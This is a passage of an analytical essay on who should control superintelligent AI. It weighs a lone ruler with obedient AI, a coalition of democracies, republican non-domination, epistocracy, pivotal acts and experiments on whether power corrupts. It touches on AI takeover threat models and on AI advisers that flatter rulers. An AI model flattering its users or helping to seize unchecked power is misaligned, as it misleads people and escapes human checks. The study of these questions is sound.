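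An obedient superintelligence would remove all these pressures. Nobody could overthrow the ruler, who would have everything they needed and could learn the truth by asking the AI. Herd expects that over decades or centuries the ruler would hear critics, ask the AI whether they had a point, and slowly settle on something like libertarian utilitarianism, by which he means freedom and wellbeing for everyone, with plenty of resources reserved for the ruler's own projects. He writes that "secure power probably purifies", where purifying means making a person's beliefs and values more coherent. The process would therefore make a mostly kind ruler kinder and a thoroughly cruel one more consistently cruel.

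Herd puts the chance of good or very good outcomes at 90–99% and of very bad ones at 1–10%, mostly from a ruler who is extremely sadistic or has no empathy. He also worries about a decent ruler who makes an enormous moral mistake and never corrects it, such as ignoring the suffering of sentient AI, and about a ruler who wants something strange, such as an empty universe to be alone in.

He still thinks it would be safer not to build such AI until people have better plans, and he would prefer a slowdown or a pause. He thinks a small cooperative group would probably be safer than one person, and much better if the public directed it. He is happy for people to share near-term models widely. He favours concentrated control partly because every additional developer is another chance for misalignment to happen, and he says he would be undecided if misalignment were not a serious danger. His preference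 also depends on his view that widely shared superintelligence would favour attackers. He had argued this in *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* (2024), and some of his readers doubted it.

### The king who ruled two countries

cousin_it replied that subjects have usually fared worse when rulers were less accountable to them, and chose an example in which the ruler stays the same. From 1885 to 1908 Leopold II was both king of Belgium and the personal owner of the Congo Free State. Bueno de Mesquita (2007), in *Leopold II and the Selectorate*, describes how he improved living conditions in the first and ran a brutal tyranny in the second. His agents in the Congo were private companies, which, as Lowes and Montero (2021) recount, extracted rubber and other resources through extreme violence. They cite an estimate that ten million people, about half the population, died between 1880 and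 1920, a period somewhat longer than Leopold's rule.

Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, a political scientist, attributes the contrast to institutions. *Dateline Congo*, adapted from his 2009 book, argues that a ruler who needs the support of many people does best by adopting good policies, while one who needs only a few supporters does best by keeping them "fat and happy". Leopold depended on the support of a great many Belgians but hardly any Congolese.

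cousin_it concludes from this that abuse depends mostly on the difference in power. Leopold's record does not quite establish that, because he had more to gain in the Congo as well as more power. Herd blames the rubber trade, and a ruler with superintelligence would have no use for rubber. But Leopold's case fits badly with Herd's emphasis on fear. He seems to have abused the Congolese for money, and his survival did not depend on the colony, since he was still king of Belgium when he gave it up in 1908.

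cousin_it had expected the reply about rubber. Suppose the ruler does not need anyone's labour. The early United States did not need the labour of Native Americans, and they fared terribly. (Herd answers that settlers wanted their land.) Then suppose the ruler is so rich that land does not matter either, and can easily spare some for favourite creatures. Nothing guarantees that the people now alive would be the favourites. The ruler could create new ones, or keep some people and discard the rest, and nobody would have any recourse.

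On Bueno de Mesquita's account, a ruler behaves well because he needs supporters, so a ruler who needs none has no such reason. Herd and cousin_it agree that the treatment of subjects would then depend entirely on the ruler's preferences. Herd thinks that is good news, because most people's preferences are mildly kind and kindness would require almost no sacrifice. cousin_it thinks a ruler's preferences are a terrible thing to depend on, and points out that even a kind ruler might have an ideology. A religious ruler, for example, could force conversion therapy on gay people for what he took to be their own good.

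cousin_it also considers several rulers with an AI each. Since looking after ordinary people uses up resources, he expects the rulers who care least about them to win. Herd also thinks that rivalry brings out the worst in rulers, which is why he wants only one superintelligence. If they are both right about this, a few people with separate AI systems would be worse than one ruler, and a small group is an improvement only if its members share a single system and cannot use it against each other.

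### Whether the ruler would want an honest adviser

Herd's argument depends on the AI adviser being honest, because the ruler is supposed to grow morally by talking to it. cousin_it objects that rulers pick advisers who agree with them, and would pick their AI in the same way. He cites the US government's demand that Anthropic's AI not restrict what the government does. A ruler with a flattering AI could drift into a private world where other people seem less and less real.

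Herd accepts that current AI systems flatter their users and that the next ones will too. But he thinks a superintelligence could hardly flatter by accident, since being superintelligent requires being good at telling truth from fantasy. The ruler would have to ask for flattery and would remember having asked, which Herd thinks would seem weak to the sort of person who seizes control. In a footnote, however, he writes that people tend to avoid those who raise emotionally difficult questions, and that this will lead rulers to tell their AI explicitly to be sycophantic. The footnote seems more realistic than the main text, because people who know they have surrounded themselves with flatterers often keep them.

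### Comfort and complacency

One commenter doubted that a perfectly comfortable ruler would grow at all. The commenter argued that moral progress often comes from hard work and unpleasant emotions that people would not have chosen. A ruler who could avoid all discomfort would need a strong inner drive to seek it out, and most people easily slip back into comfort. The commenter compared this to raising a three-year-old who gets whatever they ask for and faces only the challenges they request, and who could not be counted on to become a wise adult.

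The commenter also reconstructed the reasoning behind Herd's optimism. Suppose that on any given day there is a small chance, ε, that the ruler asks the AI for help in becoming a better person. A ruler who lives long enough will almost certainly ask. If ε is one in ten thousand, the chance of asking within a century is about 97%. But the ruler might first make another request that changes them so much that they will never ask for this help. If the daily chance of that is δ, the good request comes first with a probability of about ε/(ε + δ). That is one half if the two requests are equally likely, and one in ten if the other is nine times as likely. A longer life does not improve these odds, because it gives both requests more time to happen.

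Herd replied that he does not expect anyone's values to change. He thinks an average person's values, applied with great power and intelligence, would already produce good things for people. This is more modest than the claim that secure power makes people better, and easier to believe. But it creates a difficulty for Herd, who also holds that competition for power selects for bad people and makes them worse. If secure power does not improve people, the winner of an exceptionally fierce competition would keep whatever bad values that competition selected for or produced.

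In Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (2025), Davidson argues that people willing to seize control are more likely than most to have "dark triad" traits, meaning narcissism, psychopathy and a readiness to manipulate others. He grants Herd's point that someone who already ruled the world amid material abundance would have less reason to mistreat anyone, and might behave better once their power was secure. He still leans towards thinking that an AI takeover would be less bad than a human one.

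### Which premises lack evidence

Herd's account of the past is better supported than his forecast. Fear, greed and bad information plainly contributed to much cruelty, though historians can argue about how much. But nobody has ever held secure and unlimited power, so there is no example of a ruler who became kind once free of these influences. Herd himself says that the psychological evidence is indirect. Laboratory studies of power involve only slight, temporary forms of it and would not settle the matter either way.

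He is right that history is an imperfect guide to such a ruler. This weakens the evidence against his view but doesn't support his view, and it should leave him with a very wide range of possible outcomes. Yet his range is narrow, because he puts 90–99% on good futures and 1–10% on very bad ones, leaving almost nothing for merely poor ones. He calls his uncertainty "relatively well-calibrated" because he could not find better evidence, but forecasters show calibration by comparing past forecasts with what happened, and nobody has a record of forecasting this.

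A 1–10% risk of something horrible and permanent is also very large, and could be worth taking only if the alternatives were worse. Herd claims that a single ruler is the least bad option, but he gives no comparable figure for a world in which many people control powerful AI.

The premise that abundance removes the motive for cruelty holds for only some motives. An AI can supply food, palaces and galaxies, but it cannot make obedience or admiration from real people plentiful in the same way, and some rulers want those. A reader of Herd's essay objected that he had shown only that powerful people hurt others for profit or pleasure, and seldom for no reason. Herd replied that profit would no longer be a motive, which leaves pleasure. 80,000 Hours similarly argues that a perfectly secure ruler would have no rational need for repression but might continue it out of spite or fanaticism.

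### A coalition of democracies

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wants a group of governments to hold the lead in AI. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay from January 2026, he argued that an autocracy with the most powerful AI could make its repression almost impossible to overthrow and might then dominate other countries. In his view, only comparably powerful AI could stop it, and he worries that an early lead would keep growing. So he wants democracies to arm themselves with AI and to stop selling chips and chip-making equipment to China. He argues that if the United States and its allies achieved "predominance", they could contain autocracies as well as defend themselves.

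*Policy on the AI Exponential*, from June 2026, sets out terms for a coalition of countries. Members would share chips and the machines that make them, deny both to adversaries, coordinate their safety rules and defend one another. They would also have to reject AI-powered repression at home. The coalition would begin with democracies and admit other countries that met its standards, ideally until it included the whole world. Until then, it would try to increase both the benefits of membership and the disadvantages of staying out.

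This is a long way from rule by one person, because member states would stay sovereign and their voters could still dismiss the people in charge. Amodei does not expect power to improve anybody. His main fear about autonomous weapons is "having too small a number of 'fingers on the button'", which is roughly what Herd is prepared to accept. Among those who might abuse AI to seize power, he ranks democracies second, behind the Chinese Communist Party, and AI companies fourth. He suggests that courts or a legal panel might be able to switch off autonomous weapons, that governments should not use such weapons on their own people, and that anyone facing government action should have access to AI as capable as the government's.

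Those protections are for people inside the coalition. Someone in Lagos or Jakarta whose government had not joined would live under rules they had no vote on, backed by AI their country could not match. In *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*, Jordan Ryan (2026) objects that a closed group will struggle to verify what outsiders are doing or to persuade them that its rules are legitimate. He contrasts such a group with the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and its inspection system, which governments designed for rivals as well as friends. He admits that verification is hard, and that talks on inspecting for biological weapons collapsed in 2001 after the United States rejected the draft. Amodei can reply that his coalition is open to newcomers, but they would join on terms the founders had written.

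One country may also dominate the coalition. The companies with the strongest AI are American, so the coalition's lead would largely be American, and Amodei himself observes that safeguards against abuse are already eroding in some democracies. If the United States stopped being a democracy, its allies would need some leverage over it. Forethought treats this danger as one of the two main problems its international project must solve. Amodei requires members to reject repression but leaves each of them "full authority over its own affairs", and he does not explain how the smaller members could enforce the requirement against the country that supplies their AI.

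## The case against unchecked power, whoever holds it

Seth Herd and cousin_it disagreed about how someone who commanded a superintelligence would treat everyone else. Even if Herd were right and the ruler were kind, an older objection would still apply. People who live well only because someone powerful allows it have already lost something, even if that person never withdraws permission.

### The kind master

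They have lost non-domination, which is freedom from being subject to another's unchecked power, even if that power is used kindly. It is the central idea of republicanism, a tradition of political thought that draws on ancient Rome and is unrelated to the American Republican Party. The philosopher Philip Pettit has done more than anyone else to develop the idea.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* explains the idea through a slave owner who means well. The law lets him whip his slaves whenever he likes, but he mostly leaves them alone. If freedom is simply the absence of interference, his slaves are fairly free, and a slave who learns to read the master's moods and please him becomes freer still. Many people find that absurd. The slave's life has improved, but the master can still treat him however he likes.

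In a second example, an empire gives a colony's inhabitants no political rights but hardly governs them. They win independence, and their new government passes more laws than the empire did. If freedom is measured by the absence of interference, they have become less free. Joseph Priestley, however, argued in 1769 that Britain's American colonists were unfree even though Britain governed them lightly, because a power that could demand one penny from them could also demand their last. People outside Dario Amodei's proposed coalition of democracies would likewise depend on its restraint.

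Pettit (2024), in *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, reaches the same conclusion by comparing three theories. For Thomas Hobbes, an obstacle makes a person unfree only if it blocks the option they prefer. Isaiah Berlin pointed out that a prisoner could then become free by learning to like prison, so he required every option to be open, including those nobody wants. Pettit adds that nobody else may have the power to close any of the options at will, because a person choosing under that power acts only with its holder's permission. A ruler with an obedient superintelligence would have that power over everyone.

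The standard objection, which goes back to William Paley in 1785, is that this view of freedom is really about security, described obscurely. If the ruler is reliably kind, people can count on being left alone, and they seem to need nothing more. Pettit answers that people can be made secure either by improving the master's character or by reducing his power over them, but only the second makes them free. Someone who cares only about results will ask why the method matters if both work equally well. In practice they seldom do, because subjects can read a law that limits their ruler but can't inspect his character. This is a good reply, but anyone who makes it concedes that security was much of the reason for limiting the ruler's power.

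*Effective Altruism, Longtermism, and the Problem of Arbitrary Power*, by the political theorist Gwilym David Blunt, describes a billionaire with a decent reputation who offers you a better life than you could otherwise have. In return you become his slave, and he promises to use his power only for your benefit. Blunt would refuse, because a right that depends on someone's whim is only a privilege. The offer resembles Herd's future quite closely. But a parent who could not afford a child's medicine might accept it, and would not obviously be making a mistake. The Stanford Encyclopedia treats non-domination as one good among several. A community could regulate every detail of life by fair and well-known rules, and its members would be miserable even though no one dominated them.

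Republicans don't object to all discretion. In one of Pettit's examples, Andrea gives Bob the keys to her alcohol cupboard and tells him to return them only at twenty-four hours' notice, however much she pleads. Bob can refuse her tonight without dominating her, because he is following her instructions. Theorists disagree about what makes power controlled. Some require publicly known rules that reliably constrain it, while others require that the people it affects have a share in controlling it. An AI company that publishes rules for its models but can rewrite them whenever it likes would meet neither requirement.

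In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* (2026), Andy Konwinski, who co-founded the software company Databricks, accuses Anthropic of altering a model's behaviour without informing users. He writes that the company reversed course after researchers criticised it. Konwinski accepts that many leaders of AI companies are thoughtful people, but argues that "good intentions are not a governance system". He thinks the bad decision mattered less than the company's assumption that the decision was its to make. A company can fairly reply that it has to decide how its own product works and that customers may go elsewhere, but this reply gets weaker as the alternatives get worse.

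### What makes the expert boss

People who have spent years building AI may well understand its dangers better than the public does. In *Democratic Authority*, Estlund (2007) accepts that some political decisions are better than others and that some people know more about which ones are better, but he denies that this knowledge gives them a right to rule. He calls that inference the "expert/boss fallacy". A doctor knows more than the patient, but the doctor's right to operate comes mainly from the patient's consent.

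Suppose that one religion is true and its followers know what God wants. If knowledge gave them authority, they could rule everyone else, including people who sincerely doubt that they have this knowledge. Few atheists would accept that the pope may govern them if Catholicism is true. Estlund concludes that a justification for power has to be acceptable to every "qualified" point of view. A mistaken objection can still count if it is reasonable. He doesn't give a complete list of disqualified views, but he includes those of people who think their race should rule others.

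In *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (2006), part of an exchange on the debate site Cato Unbound, the economist Bryan Caplan replied that "because I know best" is a much better reason than "because there are more of us". He also suspected that Estlund's test came close to assuming democracy in order to prove it.

Estlund, however, defends democracy by comparing it to trial by jury, not by appealing to numbers. A proper verdict binds people even when it is wrong, so a jailer may not free a convict he believes is innocent. Verdicts bind people partly because trials are much better than chance at finding the truth. A coin flip would be just as fair, but nobody would owe it the same respect. Estlund thinks democratic decisions bind people in a similar way, because democracy does better than chance and no more accurate procedure is acceptable to all reasonable people.

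Condorcet proved in 1785 that if voters judge independently and each is slightly more likely than not to be right, a majority vote among many of them is almost certain to be right. With 1,000 independent voters who are each right 51% of the time, the majority is right about 73% of the time, and with 10,000 it is right about 98% of the time. Estlund does not claim that majorities are wise, and he refuses to rely on this theorem because voters who share a prejudice can easily do worse than chance.

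If Estlund is right, legislators have a reason to listen to the head of an AI company who understands AI better than any of them, but not a reason to obey.

### Whether ignorance should cost people their vote

Jason Brennan, by contrast, uses juries to argue for restricting the vote. In *The Right to a Competent Electorate*, Brennan (2011) imagines one jury that ignores the evidence, another that decides by conspiracy theory, and a third that convicts a defendant for being a Muslim. He argues that nobody should have to submit to any of these verdicts. He infers a "competence principle", which forbids using force to take away people's life, liberty or property, or to seriously damage their prospects, because of an incompetent or morally unreasonable decision. He applies the principle to elections because they have such effects and, he argues, many voters know very little. He would therefore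 restrict the vote to people who can show some competence, perhaps by passing an exam. Political theorists call rule by the knowledgeable "epistocracy".

Brennan also answers Estlund. He claims only that incompetent people should not be bosses, not that experts should be, so he avoids the fallacy. He admits that reasonable people will disagree about where an exam should draw the line, and that epistocracy therefore seems to fail Estlund's test of acceptability, which he accepts. He concludes that both systems are unjust but that restricted voting is less so. By his 2016 book *Against Democracy*, he was suggesting that societies experiment with epistocracy to see whether it works better.

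The best democratic reply is that the exam could select worse voters even if political knowledge helps everyone who has it. Ingham and Wiens, in *Demographic Objections to Epistocracy*, compare political knowledge to statins, which lower the risk of heart disease. People who take statins may still have more heart disease than people who don't, because they started taking them when their risk was high. Similarly, suppose political knowledge makes anyone ten percentage points more likely to pick the better candidate, but those who acquire it mostly belong to a social circle whose prejudices would leave them with a 40% chance of doing so without it. If everyone else has a 55% chance, the knowledgeable voters do worse, at 50%, and an exam that selected them would lower the quality of the electorate.

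Sean Ingham and David Wiens argue that nobody can measure who votes correctly without first settling what the correct vote is, so there is no good reason to expect the average person who passes a voter exam to choose better than the average citizen. Brennan maintains, in *Does the Demographic Objection to Epistocracy Succeed?*, that some forms of epistocracy, or rule by the knowledgeable, escape this kind of objection altogether. Even so, the burden of proof seems to fall on whoever wants to take votes away.

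The same bias could easily affect AI experts. Most people who know a great deal about frontier models chose to work on them, and many own shares in the companies that build them. Their knowledge improves their judgment, but their reasons for starting or staying in this work may distort it.

Brennan's argument gives little support to rule by a small group. He would keep competitive elections with a large electorate, and he applies the competence principle to officials as well as voters. An unchecked ruler who made a careless decision would violate the principle, and no court could overturn the decision.

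### Governing people who are not angels

Even a perfect exam would not show whether the people it selected would use their power for others. James Madison's *Federalist 51* (1788), one of the essays that urged New Yorkers to ratify the United States Constitution, assumes that people in power often won't. It argues that people would need no government if they were angels, and that a government run by angels would need no controls. Since neither is true, a constitution has to make the government strong enough to control the governed and then oblige it to control itself.

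Elections are a partial check on power, but Madison wanted further precautions. He proposed to give the people who run each branch of government both the legal means and a personal motive to resist the others. "Ambition must be made to counteract ambition", he wrote. A senator who enjoys being important will defend the powers of the Senate, and the public benefits whether or not the senator cares about the public. The arrangement is supposed to work with both sincere and ambitious people, which is a great advantage when outsiders can't tell them apart.

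Madison's plan to have ambition counteract ambition fails when legislators defend a president of their own party more eagerly than their own chamber, as they often do. Madison also thought that each branch's defences had to match the danger of attack. A court that wants to stop a president needs officials who will carry out its rulings. If the president had replaced those officials with obedient AI, the court could not stop the president, however ambitious its judges were.

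### One project with power over everyone

Owen Cotton-Barratt applies these ideas to AI in *AI, centralization, and the One Ring* (September 2024). In Tolkien's *The Lord of the Rings*, the One Ring gives its owner enormous power, and several wise characters refuse it for fear of what they would become. Cotton-Barratt compares the Ring to a single AI project far enough ahead that it could take over the world.

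Whatever the intentions behind it, such a project would be "deeply and perhaps abruptly disempowering to the rest of the world". The plans of countries, organisations and ordinary people would depend on somebody else's permission. Many might like the results, but he thinks there would still be something illegitimate about how they came about. He repeats the example of the slave with a benevolent master, and credits a reviewer with noticing how close his worry is to Pettit's. In a comment under the essay, he says he means this part of his argument to hold more or less regardless of the later consequences.

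He contrasts such a project with legitimate ways of gaining influence, including persuading others to share one's values and earning money by selling goods and services. But AI companies gain power largely by selling services, and one could in principle become far more powerful than any government without doing anything that looked improper. Under Pettit's test, that power would still be a problem, because the test concerns the position someone ends up in, however respectable each step was.

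Cotton-Barratt thinks an international coalition would be better, but it could have the same problem if citizens had not agreed to it, and they would have little chance to agree if AI advanced very fast. He also expects such a project to attract people who want power, and worries that it would insulate its leaders from the social pressures that keep most people decent. Having several projects would ease the concern, though three would still leave a lot of power in few hands. Alternatively, one project could train the strongest models and license many companies to adapt and sell them. That works only if whoever grants the licences treats the companies evenly, so the licensor would become the single point of control.

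Cotton-Barratt does not rule out building the Ring, but he would trust the decision more if the people making it understood what was wrong with it. This is sensible but limited, because a ruler's misgivings about having unchecked power do not place any check on it.

### Why seeking control may backfire

Someone who rejects the moral argument could still have practical reasons not to seek control. Richard Ngo set them out in *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies* (July 2024), which makes three claims.

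Ngo describes the AI safety community as structurally power-seeking, whatever its motives. For example, he says it prefers to give jobs and grants to people who worry about AI risk, and it tries to keep some research and models from being released. He thinks it seeks power more than most advocacy groups do, partly because its members focus on results, which power helps them get. They also feel unusual urgency, and many believe that the rest of the world will act too late. Finally, he says the community draws on an elite with similar motives, partly because the movement is young and its subject abstract. Some readers doubted the comparison, since environmental groups have wanted to reorganise whole economies. The doubt is fair because Ngo offers no measurements, but his argument requires only that the community seek enough power for outsiders to notice.

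Ngo also claims that the rest of the world resists this. People have attacked the community for withholding models and for depending on billionaire donors. Journalists have portrayed it as a conspiracy, researchers in AI ethics have asked whose values it wants AI to have, and a movement for faster, open-source AI has formed partly in opposition to it. Good arguments don't prevent these reactions. He cautions, though, that trying to avoid bad publicity often does more harm than the publicity itself.

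In an earlier essay on AI and control, Joe Carlsmith explains why it is reasonable to be suspicious of people who seek power. Most people who hear that Bob is seeking power start to worry before they learn his goals. They learned this from twentieth-century dictators, and effective altruists have found that answering "but the goal is to do good" doesn't help much. Carlsmith also considers a less flattering explanation, that people dislike power mainly when someone else has it.

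The world's defences against unchecked power are patchy, though. Blunt points out that the Gates Foundation spends roughly $5 billion a year, about as much as a major developed country's aid budget, and has helped set the agenda for global health with few of the constraints that bind a state. Critics have not stopped it. Resistance may depend less on how much power a group gains than on whether it gets in the way of somebody able to fight back, as rules for AI companies certainly do.

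Finally, Ngo claims that power-seeking will become a bigger gamble. If AI becomes as important as he expects, a small investment of money or reputation in it now may bring far more power later. But once everyone understands how valuable control of AI is, the people who are best at winning power struggles will seek it too. A community of mostly researchers would then have to compete with professional politicians and some of the world's richest companies.

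This is why he recommends legitimacy and competent decision-makers over control. Work that builds legitimacy includes informing the public and designing ways to keep power dispersed. In a later addition, he warns against believing it is one's job to *ensure* that things go well. Anyone who believes this will want to control the people who might spoil the plan. Those people resist, the situation looks more dangerous, and the planner concludes that more control is needed. He suggests contributing in ways that make a good outcome more likely if the rest of the world cooperates.

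### Two fears and two parties

Ngo developed the argument in a talk to effective altruists in Boston shortly before the 2024 American election. In the transcript, *Third-wave AI safety needs sociopolitical thinking* (Ngo, 2025), he says the movement now operates at a scale where its mistakes matter. He cites environmentalism as a warning, blaming it for obstructing nuclear power and so worsening climate change. He says AI safety could do similar damage if, for example, it made a takeover easier by centralising control over AI.

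Ngo expects nearly everyone to become worried about AI as it improves, but for different reasons. Some people fear anarchy, in which any small group can make a biological weapon, and they want central control. Others fear that a few officials or companies will use AI to control everyone else, and they want to spread it out. Ngo associated the first group with Democrats and the second with Republicans, thought both had a point, and feared that they would end up almost at war with each other. This division is simplified, and he told his audience to discount his more provocative claims by about a fifth. His claim that regulation caused Europe's slower growth deserves a larger discount. A commenter showed that, on Ngo's own figures, population growth explained almost all of the gap, although others replied that productivity had diverged too.

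He proposes as a model the American Constitution, which was meant to prevent both anarchy and tyranny. An agency that can approve or veto new AI systems would not be enough, because each side has to trust the arrangement even when the other is in office. The more important someone expects AI to be, the stronger the checks they should want on whoever regulates it. Safety advocates tend to fall short of this standard, because they expect AI to transform everything but propose a regulator suited to an ordinary industry.

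### The replies

Ngo worked at OpenAI when he wrote the post, as he disclosed at the top. Readers pointed out that OpenAI was seeking far more power than any advocacy group and might well benefit if its critics became less assertive. Ngo replied that everybody already expects companies to seek power. But people also expect factories to pollute, and that doesn't make the pollution less harmful. Ngo's job is a good reason to check his argument carefully, but it doesn't refute the argument, since the behaviour he describes is public and anyone can judge whether he describes it fairly.

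A more substantial objection is that some goals are out of reach without allies in office. A well-informed public can't inspect a data centre or sign a treaty. Ngo expects officials to start worrying about AI on their own. They may, but if they start too late to act, the patient strategy will have failed. His advice doesn't rule out having allies in government, though, and winning them openly fits well enough with pursuing legitimacy.

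A later reviewer on LessWrong gave the post a score of zero without disputing its facts, arguing that Ngo and his readers had badly underestimated polarisation. In the reviewer's account, Americans have sorted themselves socially into two camps, and under the present voting system any issue that becomes prominent will divide them. Safety advocates need public attention to get laws passed, but that attention makes the issue partisan. The reviewer thought only something like proportional representation could prevent this, however cooperative the advocates are.

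This is a serious problem for Ngo's hope of a growing coalition, but the reviewer's objection may also count against relying on friends in office. If AI safety becomes a party issue, advocates who do so will lose those friends whenever the other party wins. Polarisation therefore makes broad legitimacy more valuable as well as harder to get. Ngo had acknowledged the danger in Boston, where he said he didn't know how to prevent it. He also told that audience he had just posted a thread arguing that a Republican victory would probably be better, which shows how hard it is to stay out of party politics.

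### Whether events have borne Ngo out

His forecast that struggles over AI would intensify looks right. The American government has demanded that Anthropic's AI not restrict it, though two years earlier few politicians would have thought a language model's behaviour worth fighting over. AI companies and safety advocates have also both spent money on elections.

The claim about backlash is harder to assess because nobody can observe how 2025 would have gone if the community had behaved differently. Konwinski's complaint fits the claim closely, since he criticizes a company known for its concern with safety, and more for its presumption than its motives. But companies that stood to lose money from regulation would have opposed it however humbly anyone proposed it. Ngo's critics similarly argued that accelerationists, who want AI to advance as fast as possible, would have clashed with safety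 advocates anyway.

The community has followed his advice only in part. The work of Forethought and 80,000 Hours on power concentration is the kind he recommended, though he may not have prompted it. Over the same period, Carlsmith and others took jobs at the companies where the power is accumulating. Because the cooperative strategy has been only partly tried, we can't conclude from its failure to prevent polarisation that seeking control would have gone better.

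### When there is no time to ask

Suppose a few people discover that a rival is about to switch on an AI system that will probably kill everyone. They have no time to persuade anybody, but they could stop it by seizing control of the world's computing power. Some people who worry about AI have reasoned from cases like this. According to Carlsmith, the blogger Scott Alexander wants a "Gardener" over the whole universe to end destructive competition, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and influential writer on AI risk, thinks only a "pivotal act" can stop everyone else from building lethal AI. Yudkowsky's illustration, which he says is not a real proposal, is to burn all the specialised chips that AI runs on. Carlsmith asks what else a group capable of that could do. He thinks both writers seem willing to risk a Stalin, and he leaves open which threats would justify the risk.

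Blunt likens such arguments to the "supreme emergency" that dictators have always used to set aside the law. The resemblance is real, but some emergencies do justify extreme measures. Non-domination is one good among several, and people have to be alive to benefit from it. If the only alternative were extinction, most people would presumably prefer to live for a while under an unchecked ruler. A flat rule against ever taking power without consent is therefore hard to defend, so it matters a great deal who decides whether an emergency exists.

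Estlund supplies the most promising argument for people who want to act without consent. He thinks that refusing someone's authority can lack moral force if the refusal is itself wrong. Suppose I have helped you a great deal lately and badly need help cleaning my garage. If it would be wrong for you to refuse to work under my direction, Estlund thinks you may be obliged to follow it even though you never agreed. A would-be rescuer could make the same argument to the whole world. But Estlund adds that I may not *force* you to clean the garage. He also requires that a justification for power be acceptable to all reasonable points of view. Reasonable people disagree about how close AI is to killing everyone, and even more about who should take charge if it is. The argument works best when the danger is so plain that no reasonable person denies it, and then asking for consent would usually succeed.

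The Roman Republic dealt with the shortage of time in an emergency by having one person declare the emergency and another receive the power. A consul, normally at the Senate's request, named a dictator for up to six months. This arrangement worked for about three centuries, while no dictator was strong enough to ignore the limit. Sulla and then Caesar later held the office without the time limit, each after winning a civil war with an army loyal to himself.

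A modern government could follow the better half of this example with an arrangement like Andrea's instructions to Bob. A legislature could decide in advance which official may shut down a data centre and on what evidence, how soon the order lapses, and who reviews it. The official could then act within minutes, using power that others had lent on terms they chose.

That leaves the case in which somebody acts without such arrangements in place. A person who breaks down a neighbour's door to put out a fire has a good excuse for breaking in, but not for staying to live there. Ngo compares the AI safety community to first responders, who are essential but would make a mess of things if they tried to do the whole job. Michael Walzer wanted society to judge leaders who do wrong for good reasons, which it can do only if it still has some power over them afterwards. Society can still put someone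 on trial for sabotaging a single dangerous machine. It can't force a trial on a group that ends the emergency by becoming the only one with superintelligence, and that group would also decide when the emergency was over.

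## Whether good intentions survive holding power

A group that took control in an emergency might sincerely mean to give it back. Whether it did would depend partly on how power affects the people who hold it. The historian Lord Acton thought that power "tends to corrupt", and many rulers seem to have proved him right. But powerful people could behave badly for at least three reasons, which have very different implications for a well-meaning person considering seeking power.

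### Three explanations for the same behaviour

Power may change people, making someone who starts out decent more self-interested. Or bad people may gain power more often, because they want it more and will do more to get it. This selection effect would make power-holders worse than average even if holding power didn't change them. Or power may reveal motives people already had, because those who no longer need anyone's approval can act as they please.

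Giving power to people chosen by lot would help tell these explanations apart. If power changes people, the winners should start to behave worse than the losers, including winners who were decent before. If powerful people behave badly because ruthless people are more likely to gain power, the winners should behave like everyone else, since a lottery does not favour the ruthless. If power reveals character, kind winners should act more kindly and selfish ones more selfishly, so the winners' average behaviour might hardly change.

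In *Does power corrupt?*, Ajeya Cotra points out that the practical advice differs too. A good person should avoid power if it corrupts, but should seek it if corrupt people tend to win it, to make up for them. Cotra suspects the second pattern is more robust. Her example is Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency billionaire and effective altruist convicted of fraud. She thinks he was the same reckless gambler before and after he made his billions, and that much of the danger came from an ideology he sincerely held. She also knows of few clear cases of people who sought power specifically to improve the world, and thinks many of them turned out fine.

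Cases like Bankman-Fried's can't be used to distinguish between the explanations, because power wasn't assigned at random. Experimenters can assign it at random, but only in small amounts.

### Handing out power by lot

*Replication of Kipnis' "Does Power Corrupt?"* (MacLellan, 2013) describes a 1972 experiment in which David Kipnis made 28 business students supervisors in a simulated job. Half could give raises, dock pay or transfer people, while the rest could only use persuasion. The supervisors with these powers relied on persuasion alone in 16% of their 198 attempts to influence a worker. They also gave their workers lower ratings and were less likely to think the workers had any motivation of their own. Only 35% wanted to meet their worker for a coffee or a Coke, compared with 79% of the supervisors without powers.

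A sample of 28 business students is very small and may not be typical. When MacLellan looked for a published replication four decades later, none of the experts he asked knew of one. His own pilot covered only 28 attempts to influence a worker and did not reproduce the result. Supervisors who had powers used them in about one in sixteen attempts.

In *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone*, Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues (2015) ran a much stronger test, with real money and no deception. In their first experiment, they picked 162 leaders at random from a group of Swiss students. Each leader decided once how to split points with anonymous followers in the same room. By default, the leader got 220 points and each follower got 190. A leader with one follower could give up 10 points so that the follower gained 20, or take an extra 50 so that the follower lost 60. Some leaders could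 also take an extra 150, which caused a loss of 180. Some leaders had three followers, who shared these losses.

*Does power corrupt the mind?* (Giurge, van Dijke and colleagues, 2019) later used the same design with 149 leaders at another European university. The table shows the chance that a leader chose an option that increased their own earnings but reduced the group's total. The figures for Bendahan and colleagues are estimates from their statistical model, while those for Giurge and colleagues are the shares of leaders in each group who chose such an option.

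| Leader's position | Bendahan and colleagues | Giurge and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| One follower, three options | 39% | 24% |
| Three followers, three options | 61% | 26% |
| One follower, four options | 59% | 53% |
| Three followers, four options | 78% | 47% |

Having more options led to more selfish choices in both experiments. Having more followers did so only in the original, and that may have happened for reasons other than power corrupting leaders, because when a leader took an extra 50 points, a single follower lost 60 but each of three followers lost only 20. The fourth option also tripled the reward for selfishness, and someone choosing at random would pick a harmful option half the time with two among four, but only a third of the time with one among three. The experiments therefore show that people with more power did more harm, but they don't fully establish that power changed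 them.

The second experiment by Bendahan and colleagues tests this more directly. Before anyone knew who would lead, the participants said what a responsible leader should choose, and only 3% picked the harmful option. The 168 leaders then made fifteen decisions each. After five rounds, 72 of them, chosen at random, got two more followers, and after ten they could also choose the most lucrative harmful option. The estimated chance that one of these leaders would choose a harmful option in every round rose from 20% in the first five rounds to 25% in the next five and 39% in the last five. For the other leaders it stayed at about 14%. Among leaders who had rejected the harmful option beforehand, 47% of those with little power kept to their own standard in the last ten rounds, compared with 19% of those with more power.

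These leaders broke a rule they had endorsed shortly before, but most of the rise came when the prize grew, so temptation explains at least part of it. Leaders who scored well on an honesty questionnaire made fewer harmful choices at the start, but honesty did not detectably protect them from the effect of extra power. This result is more worrying for anyone who relies on leaders' good character. Testosterone seemed to matter more, as the effect of power was over twice as large in leaders with high testosterone as in those with low testosterone.

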